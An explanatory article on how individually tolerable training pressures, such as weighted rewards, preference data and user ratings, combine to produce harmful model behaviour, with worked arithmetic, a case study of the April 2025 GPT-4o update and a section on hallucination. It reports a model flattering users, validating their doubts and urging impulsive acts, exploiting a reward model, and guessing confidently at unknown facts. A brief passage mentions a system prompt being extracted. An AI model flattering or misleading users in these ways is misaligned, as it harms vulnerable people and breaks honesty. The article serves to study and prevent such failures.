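# How Individually Tolerable Training Pressures Combine to Produce Harmful AI Behaviour

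## How training shapes a model, and how several pressures add up

A large language model is a computer program that generates text piece by piece, drawing each piece from a set of probabilities. Developers shape those probabilities by training the model in several stages, each with its own data and measure of success. A training pressure is anything in that process, such as an objective, a reward signal or a skew in the data, that makes some behaviour more likely. One model comes under many pressures, which developers often test separately.

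Training pressures that each pass a separate test can therefore still produce a harmful model together. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributed the flattery to several changes that "had looked beneficial individually". Each change may have had a small effect of the same kind, with the total passing a threshold that no single change had reached. Or one change may have altered the effect of another. These two cases call for different tests and different fixes, and telling them apart takes some arithmetic.

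### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across a very large collection of text. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes an openly released model that was pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens, then trained on about 100 billion more with an emphasis on science and reasoning, and then extended to longer documents. Pretraining puts pressure on the model to produce text that plausibly continues what came before, which favours true statements only to the extent that they are also likely.

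The result is a base model, which may well continue a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. At OpenAI, people write some of these examples and existing models write others. This training pushes the model to resemble the examples in every respect, including habits of tone or length that their writers never meant to teach.

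Developers then use preference data, which record which of two or more answers a rater, either a person or another model, liked better. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard pipeline, in which developers use these records to train a reward model, a separate program that predicts which answer a rater would prefer. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and adjusts the assistant directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Both methods push the assistant towards whatever separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones, which may include features nobody intended to reward.

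The developers of the open OLMo 3 pipeline built about half of their preference pairs by taking the preferred answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected answer from a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, so that the student model would learn from the difference in quality. But the large model is also 22.5 times as likely as the small one to abandon a correct answer when a user objects. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that the student did this 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after the preference stage. Training on the pairs from those two models alone gave a rate of 35%. Swapping the labels, so that the small model's answers became the preferred ones, gave 0.6%, which is strong evidence that the preference pairs caused the behaviour. Reading the data would not have revealed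 the problem, because among some 260,000 pairs the researchers found only 11 in which a user corrected a fact, and none in which the model gave in.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and an update makes the highly rated answers more likely and the others less likely. For mathematics or code, the score can come from an automatic check of the result, a method that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For most other tasks, it comes from a reward model or from users. Developers rarely rely on one score. OpenAI's list covers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's published rules of behaviour, and popular with users. According to *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chip maker NVIDIA, developers commonly combine such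 scores by giving each a weight and adding them up. Training then pushes the model towards whatever kind of answer gets a high total.

Commercial developers repeat these stages and keep revising the preference data, reward models and safety policies, so the mix of pressures changes from one version of a product to the next.

### What "tolerable" means

A pressure is tolerable if, when a developer adds it to an otherwise unchanged training recipe, the unwanted behaviour measured in the resulting model stays within the applicable limit. This does not show that the pressure is harmless, since it may well have made the behaviour somewhat more common. The result also applies only to that test, limit and recipe, so the same pressure remains untested in a recipe that already contains two others.

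Developers normally test parts of training separately. OpenAI describes testing many small adjustments independently, merging them into one model and evaluating that model before launch, but this final evaluation can only catch the problems it measures. Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, observe that developers and researchers typically design and evaluate whole training stages in isolation too, although each stage starts from the model the previous one produced.

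### The formula for several rewards

If reinforcement learning pursued nothing but the score, it would drive the model towards whichever answer scores highest, however strange. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model. Training then tries to maximise

average total reward − β × (distance from the starting model).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL: the average, over answers drawn from the new model, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. For this objective the ideal result has a known form:

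new(y | x) ∝ old(y | x) × exp( [w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)] / β )

x is the prompt and y is one complete answer to it. The starting model produces that answer with probability old(y | x), and the ideally trained model produces it with probability new(y | x). Each r is one reward signal's score for the answer, and each w is the weight the developer has put on that signal. β sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. "Exp" is the exponential function, e raised to the power in brackets. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the results for all answers to the same prompt by a common number, Z, makes them sum to one.

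The proof is short. Write R for the weighted sum of rewards and q for any candidate model. Substituting the formula into the definition of KL and rearranging gives

average R under q − β × KL(q, old) = β log Z − β × KL(q, new).

The term β log Z does not depend on q, and KL is never negative, so the right-hand side is largest when q equals the new model in the formula. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives the result in essentially this way and traces its history through statistical physics and control theory. According to Dymetman, language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

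For several pressures at once, the useful consequence concerns odds. Take two possible answers to the same prompt, a bad one and a good one, and divide the formula for one by the formula for the other. Z cancels. An exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, which leaves

new odds = old odds × exp(w₁d₁/β) × exp(w₂d₂/β) × … × exp(wₙdₙ/β),

where each d is the amount by which that reward scores the bad answer above the good one. Every reward contributes one factor. A reward that scores the two equally contributes a factor of 1 and drops out, and one that marks the bad answer down contributes a factor below 1. In logarithms the factors become terms in a sum, so each reward adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds.

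Small differences in score can have a large effect. If β is 0.1 and a reward that runs from 0 to 1 has a weight of 1, scoring the bad answer 0.16 higher than the good one multiplies the bad answer's odds by about 5.

### A behaviour that starts at 1%

Suppose a model initially shows some bad behaviour in 1% of its answers, which is odds of 1 to 99, and each of three pressures multiplies those odds by 5.

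| Pressures present | Odds of the behaviour | Share of answers | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1.0% | −4.60 |
| Any one | 5 to 99 | 4.8% | −2.99 |
| Any two | 25 to 99 | 20.2% | −1.38 |
| All three | 125 to 99 | 55.8% | 0.23 |

A developer who accepts any rate under 5% would approve each of the three pressures separately, then ship a model that misbehaves in more than half of its answers. Adding up the separate results would not predict this either. Each pressure alone raises the rate by 3.8 percentage points, so adding three such rises to the original 1% gives only about 12.4%.

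The third pressure in the example multiplies the odds by 5, just as the first did. Each such multiplication adds the same amount to the log-odds, but it changes the percentage much less near 0 or 100 than in the middle. The starting rate matters for the same reason. If the behaviour had begun at 1 in 100,000 answers, the same three pressures would have raised it to only about 1 in 800, though that may be bad enough for some behaviours. How much damage later pressures can do therefore depends largely on which behaviours the model has after pretraining and how often they occur.

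### When a jump counts as an interaction

Two pressures interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Epidemiologists have a standard measure for this, which papers such as *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* call the interaction contrast. It needs four measurements:

rate with both − rate with the first only − rate with the second only + rate with neither.

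If each factor adds the same amount whether or not the other is present, the contrast is zero. For two of the pressures in the example, the contrast in rates is 20.2 − 4.8 − 4.8 + 1.0, or 11.6 percentage points (11.5 without intermediate rounding), which looks like strong evidence that the pressures reinforce each other. In log-odds, the same contrast is −1.38 + 2.99 + 2.99 − 4.60, which is zero, so the pressures do not interact on that scale. On a third scale, ratios of rates, the contrast is negative. Each pressure alone multiplies the rate by 4.8, which would give a combined rate of 23.1%, but the actual combined rate is 20.2%.

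This is an old problem in medicine. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) illustrates it with data on lung cancer. The risk was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had worked with asbestos, 0.95% for smokers, 0.67% for people exposed to asbestos, and 4.50% for people with both. On the additive scale, the combined increase in risk exceeds the sum of the separate increases by about 3 percentage points. On the multiplicative scale, the combined effect is smaller than the product of the separate effects, by a factor of 0.78 for risk ratios and 0.80 for odds ratios. The paper points out that if two causes both have an effect, they must interact on at least one of these scales. Reporting "an interaction" without naming the scale therefore tells the reader very little.

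Which scale to use depends on the question. VanderWeele and Knol recommend plain differences in risk for public health decisions, because these show how many people are affected. The same argument applies to a company deciding whether to release a model, since users will face the 20.2% rate whatever its cause. Log-odds are better suited to testing whether the pressures affect one another, because ideal training adds them up on that scale. A surprising jump in the percentage is worth acting on, but it isn't enough to establish how the pressures combined.

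The rule of one factor per reward is exact when comparing two particular answers, but a rate such as "20% flattering answers" covers a whole class of answers whose rewards vary. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the case for classes. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the paper's β is the reciprocal of the one used here.) Its result implies that training multiplies the odds of a bad answer by the average of exp(total reward/β) over the bad answers, divided by the same average over the good ones, with both averages taken under the starting model.

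The average effect of two rewards combined can differ considerably from the product of their average effects. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of bad answer, and neither reward changes the weight of the good ones. The first reward multiplies the weight of one kind by 9 and leaves the other alone, for an average factor of 5. If the second reward does the same, the kind they both favour grows by a factor of 81, the average factor is 41, and the behaviour reaches 29.3%. If the second reward instead favours the other kind, the average factor is 9 and the behaviour reaches only 8.3%. In both cases, either reward alone gives the familiar 4.8%, and neither reward's scores depend on the other. So even a contrast in log-odds can arise because two rewards favour the same kind of answer, or different kinds, within a category that an evaluator has defined broadly.

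### Four routes to joint harm

Tolerable pressures can lead to harm together in at least four ways.

- Accumulation: several pressures push the same way, each with the effect on the log-odds that it would have alone.
- A weakened restraint: a new signal reduces the force of an older one that had kept the behaviour rare.
- Interaction proper: a pressure's effect on the log-odds changes in size or direction because another is present.
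- Carry-over: behaviour from one condition or stage of training appears in another.

Training pressures can easily add up by accident because reward signals overlap. Olaleye, Moribo and Meribe (2026) note in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that when a developer adds correlated rewards together, anything they share is counted once for each reward that includes it. If user ratings and a helpfulness model both slightly favour agreeable answers, agreeableness is counted twice, even though nobody chose to give it extra weight. Olaleye and colleagues propose removing the overlap mathematically, but this carries its own risk. When they tried it on two nearly identical rewards, training drove down the one with the smaller weight.

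A restraint on a harmful behaviour can weaken even when no training signal favours that behaviour. If a primary reward multiplies the odds of flattery by 1/25, halving its weight to make room for a new signal changes the factor to 1/5, because the weight is in the exponent. The odds of flattery are then five times higher, though no reward scores flattery higher than before. In its account of the April 2025 update, OpenAI said it suspected a similar effect.

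A restraint can weaken even when its assigned weight stays the same. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average total score from each answer's total, and divides the result by the spread of the totals. If a restraint has a spread of 1 and the developer adds an unrelated signal with a spread of 3, the total has a spread of about 3.2, and the restraint's contribution to each update drops to less than a third of what it was. *CorrGRPO* (2026) describes the general problem, in which correlated rewards on large scales can dominate the division and suppress the signal from smaller ones. This is strictly a kind of interaction, since the restraint's effect depends on the other signals, but it deserves its own name because the repair is different. The developer restores the restraint and leaves the new signal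 alone.

A restraint may also keep its full strength and still be outweighed by the other rewards. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained small models on mathematics with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity, using nine established ways of combining them. With nearly every method, Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers became shorter and clearer while accuracy fell from its peak. On Qwen3-1.7B, only the plain weighted sum produced that trade-off. Lu and Jiang explain the direction of change with a covariance rule. For a small update, an objective improves if answers with a high total score also tend to do well on that objective, and gets worse if they tend to do badly on it. This depends on which answers the model currently produces, so a set of rewards that worked well on last year's model is only limited evidence that it will work well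 on this year's.

Developers sometimes design rewards to interact. Liu and colleagues describe rewards that count only when another score clears a threshold, such as a bonus for brevity that the model receives only if its answer is correct. Without this condition, the bonus would make short wrong answers more likely. Developers use such conditions because adjusting the weight of each reward often isn't enough. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than the others, training tends to maximise it more or less regardless of its weight.

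Training stages can also interact, as Acikgoz and colleagues show most clearly. They used distillation, in which a larger "teacher" model scores a student's answers token by token. Distillation raised the original student's accuracy by 10.3 percentage points. But when they applied distillation from the same teacher to a copy of the student that reinforcement learning had already brought to 38.5%, still below the teacher, its accuracy fell to 28.4%. This reversal appears whether accuracy is measured in percentages or log-odds, because a change of scale can make an interaction vanish when both effects point the same way but cannot turn a gain into a loss. The result concerns skill at mathematics and science, so it is not evidence about harmful behaviour as such.

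The OLMo 3 experiment shows carry-over between training stages. Only 4% of the preference data consisted of conversations with more than one turn, yet after preference training the model gave way more often when a user objected, a behaviour that takes at least two turns. The rate then stayed roughly stable through the reinforcement learning stage that followed, so an evaluator who looked only at that stage would have been right to find nothing wrong with it.

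### Where the formula stops holding

The formula describes where training ends if the model can represent any set of probabilities and the optimiser runs until no further gain is possible. Real training stops earlier. Some developers also leave out the penalty, and the formula then has no useful end point, only a model that always gives its highest-scoring answer. However, Lu and Jiang show that each small idealised update adds to the log-odds of a bad answer an amount proportional to that answer's advantage in total score. A developer who stops after a fixed number of these updates therefore gets the same multiplication of factors, with the number and size of the updates replacing 1/β.

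Rescaling can stop pressures from adding up. GRPO divides by the spread of the total rewards, so three identical rewards produce exactly the same updates as one. In the worked example, three copies of a single pressure would multiply the odds by 5, not 125, if there were no other reward. If a fourth reward favours different behaviour, the three copies do have more influence than one would, and the fourth has less. How strongly pressures accumulate therefore depends on details of the algorithm that most public descriptions of commercial models leave out.

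The formula also treats all the rewards as acting at once, whereas training happens in stages, and the order of those stages matters in practice. Order would make no difference if every stage were a reward stage that reached its ideal, with a penalty for straying from its own starting point, because the factors would multiply to the same product in any order. Supervised fine-tuning does not have this form. According to *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025), running supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning degrades a model substantially, probably because fine-tuning makes much larger changes to the model's internal numbers and overwrites what came before. A late stage can therefore erase restraints from earlier training as well as faults.

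Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) tested this approximation in *PoEM*. They trained small language models on one reward each, combined them by the formula to predict the result of training on a weighted sum of the rewards, and compared the prediction with actual training on that sum. (The combination rule appeared earlier in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024).) For rewards on correctness and length in mathematics, the prediction came within 1.3 percentage points of the real accuracy and within 15 tokens of the real average length. With learned reward models, the prediction recovered between 78% and 108% of the gain in reward that actual training achieved. The predictions were less accurate with simple programmed rewards, where the training recipe discards the scale of the reward. They underestimated how far the model would move, and the underestimate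 grew with the number of rewards in the sum, until the researchers applied a correction for strength.

These results are encouraging for average behaviour in small models. But harmful behaviour is often rare, and Hamidieh and colleagues did not test whether the method predicts rare failures that their calibration samples miss. Theoretical work by Shapira and colleagues gives some reason to worry about this. They show that as training gets stronger, a few uncommon answers with extremely high rewards can come to dominate the average for their whole class. A behaviour that declines under mild training may therefore grow under strong training.

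## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the incident. OpenAI began releasing an updated version on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once that it flattered them. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

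OpenAI monitored the new version over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that it was not behaving as intended. To limit the damage quickly, the company changed the system prompt late that night (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation). On Monday 28 April it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The flattery was probably the least dangerous part of the model's behaviour, though it got most of the attention. In its fuller account of 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions. The company linked this to mental health risks and emotional over-reliance. It added that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that its safety work had not focused primarily on this use.

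### OpenAI's explanation

The April 2025 update was one of a series of updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, each of which combined many adjustments that OpenAI had tested separately. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers built many candidate versions with slightly different recipes, kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried these on some users. A version known internally as HH won because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

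OpenAI said the update included, among other changes, better use of user feedback, better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations), and fresher data. The feedback change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believed that user feedback had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

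OpenAI did not say what the primary reward measured, how much weight each signal had, or how memory and fresher data could weaken a reward. In its first account, it said it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, so the April update may have used them in a new way or more heavily, rather than for the first time.

### A weakened restraint in numbers

Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a poor business plan, and the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one. The main reward scores the honest answer higher by 1.0. The user reward scores the flattering answer higher by 1.5. If the weights are 0.7 for the main reward and 0.3 for the user reward, the honest answer leads by

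0.7 × 1.0 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.25.

At equal weights of 0.5 it trails by the same amount:

0.5 × 1.0 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25.

Neither reward has changed its opinion of either answer. The order flips when the user reward's weight passes 0.4.

The weights add up to one, so raising one lowers the other. This combines two effects, which the table shows separately. The table uses the formula for ideal training with a penalty strength β of 0.1, and assumes that the starting model gives the two answers equally often.

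| Main weight | User weight | Honest answer's lead | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 7.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 37.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 62.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 92.4% |

The weaker main reward accounts for 0.2 of the total swing of 0.5, and the stronger user reward accounts for 0.3. The two effects add up on the log-odds scale. If the user reward stayed at 0.5, the main reward would have to exceed 0.75 to repair the model, so restoring it to 0.7 would not be enough.

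The example also shows how a restraint can weaken unnoticed. If the main reward had the full weight of 1, the honest answer would lead by 1.0. Moving 0.3 of the weight to user ratings removes three quarters of that lead, but the honest answer still scores higher, so a developer who checks only the ranking would see no problem.

Memory could affect the same sum by changing what users reward. Suppose users like flattery more when it is tailored to their history, so the user reward's preference for it grows from 1.5 to 2.0. At weights of 0.7 and 0.3, honesty still leads by 0.10. If the preference instead stays at 1.5 and the weights move to 0.65 and 0.35, honesty leads by 0.125. With both changes, honesty trails by 0.05. The two separate effects, added together, would produce only half of that deficit. The other half arises because the larger weight multiplies the larger preference. This is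 one way OpenAI's account could be right, but nothing it has published shows that it happened.

### Why the checks did not stop the release

OpenAI had several layers of testing in place, and the update got through all of them.

The offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good. None of the tests OpenAI used for release decisions tracked sycophancy, even though the company's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI was researching mirroring and emotional reliance but had not made that research part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

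OpenAI then ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns with those of other users. The users who got the new version liked it. But OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so good ratings were close to guaranteed even if the reward was faulty, and they were weak evidence that the training had gone well.

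Choosing the winner by A/B test may have made the flattery worse. Shapira and colleagues analyse "best-of-N" selection, where a developer samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. They prove that this makes a bad behaviour more common if it is over-represented among the highest-scoring answers, and that a larger N shifts the choice further towards the extremes. Their theorem concerns answers from a single model, but the same reasoning applies to choosing between model versions. If users like flattery and the candidates differ in how much they flatter, the most popular candidate will tend to be a flattering one. OpenAI did not include this pressure in its list of causes, perhaps because it acts after training.

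The expert testers came closest to catching the problem. OpenAI says that some of them found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that their concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH validated users in over-the-top language and was too eager to prolong conversations, and three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. If that is right, the check worked and managers overruled it. Both accounts agree that OpenAI put the favourable numbers ahead of the testers' judgement. The post-training researcher Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, finds this unsurprising, since a laboratory may have hundreds of measurements before a release and its researchers habitually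 trust them over a gut feeling.

OpenAI's safety tests targeted problems other than flattery. The tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, such as someone seeking dangerous instructions. A user who asks for an opinion on a bad plan isn't malicious, and a warm reply breaks no rule about forbidden content. OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health, and it measured hallucination and deception, mainly to track progress over time. It used red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, for frontier models and risky new products, and it expected this update to be fairly subtle.

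### Could user feedback alone explain it?

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It reported no ablation, such as a version trained without the thumbs reward or without the memory changes. The rollback removed every change at once, so it could not show how much each one contributed.

OpenAI's statement that each change had looked beneficial on its own is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the release process had no sycophancy test and the separate trials probably did not measure sycophancy. The reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have been unacceptable from the start. In that case, OpenAI's failure was mainly that it did not test this reward for sycophancy, rather than that it did not test the changes together.

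Several accounts blame the thumbs reward alone. In its first statement, OpenAI said only that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI teams examined how HH was trained and concluded that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Lambert suspects that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict thumbs ratings and that GPT-4o then learned to exploit it. Later research has sometimes simplified the explanation further. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of how sycophantic chatbots mislead novices, attributes the weakened restraint on sycophancy to "this change", meaning the thumbs reward, where OpenAI had written "these changes".

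In theory, one such reward is enough to increase sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues prove that, under mild training, sycophancy rises if the reward, on average, scores agreement with a user's false belief above correction. In the worked example, a single change, adding a user reward under a fixed total weight, both promotes flattery and weakens the restraint. The thumbs signal alone could therefore have "weakened" OpenAI's primary reward.

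*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, graded the answers in three public collections of human preference data by how far they agreed with the user. People chose the more agreeable answer more often, but not by much. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in one collection of crowdworkers' choices, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between answers to their own questions, and only 1.5 in a collection built to capture diverse values. Much of the preference was for agreement with users who were right.

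A weak preference can become a strong training pressure. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 28.4% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, with the rest tied. Excluding ties, the odds favoured the agreeable answer by 1.43 to 1. A standard reward model that learned nothing else from the data would score the agreeable answer higher by the natural logarithm of 1.43, or 0.36. With β at 0.1, giving this reward full weight would multiply the odds of an agreeable answer by about 37, and giving it a weight of 0.3 would multiply them by about 3. Real reward models learn many other things, so this calculation only illustrates how much optimisation can amplify a mild bias.

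The averages also obscure the results for the most relevant conversations, in which users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters. The gap there was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 among the crowdworkers and −2.3 in the diverse-values collection. This fits a suggestion by the researcher John Schulman, quoted by Lambert, that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings work this way. However, the three collections differ in many other ways, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited the data without training models on it.

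In May 2025 OpenAI said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since provided better evidence by testing 14 models, including GPT-4o, with and without a paragraph describing the user directly before the question. A profile that matched the user raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 6.97 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. When a long technical conversation separated the matching profile from the question, its effect fell to 3.87 points.

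So memory can plausibly add to sycophancy by itself. But the experiment used synthetic profiles and changed what a finished model reads, not how it was trained, so it cannot show how much the memory changes contributed to HH. It also didn't vary the training reward, which would be necessary to find out whether memory and user feedback strengthen each other. Lambert notes that features tailored to each user are very hard to test before release, because a developer has to invent test users who cover the range of real ones.

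Outsiders also suspected the system prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the fix. The earlier prompt told the model to "match the user's vibe", and the later one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The software developer Willison (2025) published a comparison of the two, then added that OpenAI had confirmed that the "vibe" phrase was not the cause and that the new prompt was a temporary fix.

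Personality goals are a less obvious candidate. OpenAI wanted the update to make the default personality feel more intuitive, and it conceded in its first account that traits such as supportiveness can have unintended side effects. To test how this might happen, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading instructions for 20 desirable values, without mentioning sycophancy, and then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the resulting scores. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that validated the user's views. After 1,000 training steps, the model trained for supportiveness agreed inappropriately 5.98 percentage points more often than one trained for the opposite value. The average difference across all 20 values was 2.95 points, but the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to show an effect. A main reward that includes such goals may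 therefore restrain sycophancy less than its designers think.

The problem also predated the April update. OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, and Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of those sycophantic updates, and OpenAI kept it for its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The model's existing tendency to flatter is therefore part of the explanation. The same thumbs reward might have done less damage to a model that had reliably corrected its users.

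User feedback is therefore the best-supported cause, and it could have been enough on its own. The other changes may also have made a material difference, and they may have interacted, but these are only suspicions.

### Aftermath and later tests

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch.

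The harm to users is hard to attribute to one version of ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits. The withdrawn update, HH, cannot account for all of the harm, because it was in general use for only a few days and some of the troubling conversations began in March. Versions that OpenAI considered good enough to keep were probably involved in much of it.

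With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI addressed sycophancy in training rather than through the prompt. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that developers scored answers for sycophancy on conversations resembling real use and used that score as a reward signal. In terms of the worked example, this adds a restraint alongside the main reward. On a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and its reasoning version 0.040 (lower is better). In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. These are large improvements, but if the tests used the same kind of score as the training, they could miss any form of sycophancy that the score overlooks.

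OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update to how ChatGPT responds to users in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour. But commercial pressure remained. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the same month the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with people. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

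By 2026 OpenAI's published tests had shifted towards particular harms. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on mental health conversations with simulated adversarial users, hallucinations in user-flagged cases, and deception. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers an October update to two related models, adds the MentalHealthBench benchmark. The Astra card's chapters on safety, health and alignment contain no section named for sycophancy, although OpenAI may measure it under another heading. Simulated users can keep pressing a model over several turns, which the fixed messages of 2025 could not do. But a model that handles a crisis well could still flatter users in other conversations, for example by praising a bad business plan.

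Outside researchers test for that more ordinary kind of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to invite undeserved agreement. They marked in advance whether each claim was valid, so that a model isn't penalized for agreeing with a user who is right. Without any user profile, the 14 models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The average was 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. The models tested included GPT-5.2 but none from the GPT-6 generation.

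## Confident false answers from plausible text, rare facts and exam-style grading

A chatbot can mislead people even when they have no opinion for it to flatter. In May 2025, the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and his co-authors asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

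In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of how confident false answers arise and why they persist. Pretraining teaches a model to produce plausible text, including text about facts too rare for it to learn. Tests that mark every answer right or wrong then give higher scores to models that guess than to models that admit ignorance. The same four researchers, three of them at OpenAI, published a revised version in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

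### From judging statements to generating them

The theory starts with judging whether a given statement is valid, which is a simpler task than writing. Anyone can use a language model for this by checking how probable the model makes the statement. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that performs badly on this task must also generate errors.

Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. Assume that the training data contain no errors at all. Now build a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The judge accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The share of wrong verdicts is the misclassification rate, and the theorem is

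error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error, and |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted texts and their total probability in the training distribution.

The proof has separate cases for accepted errors and rejected valid texts. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. If the judge accepts an error, the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its share of the test. If δ is zero, the model gives the rejected texts the same total probability as the training distribution does, and the training distribution puts all of that probability on valid texts. But the model gives each rejected valid text at most 1/|E|, and so at most |V|/|E| to all of them together. The rest goes to errors.

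The bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as an example with birthdays shows. Suppose the training data always answer birthday questions with a date, and the model is asked for a birthday it has never seen. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". With no information about which date is right, the model gives each one a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The judge therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. δ is zero, so the bound is 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

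### Why pretraining keeps the calibration term small

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. δ measures a weak form of miscalibration, because it compares the model with the data at a single threshold.

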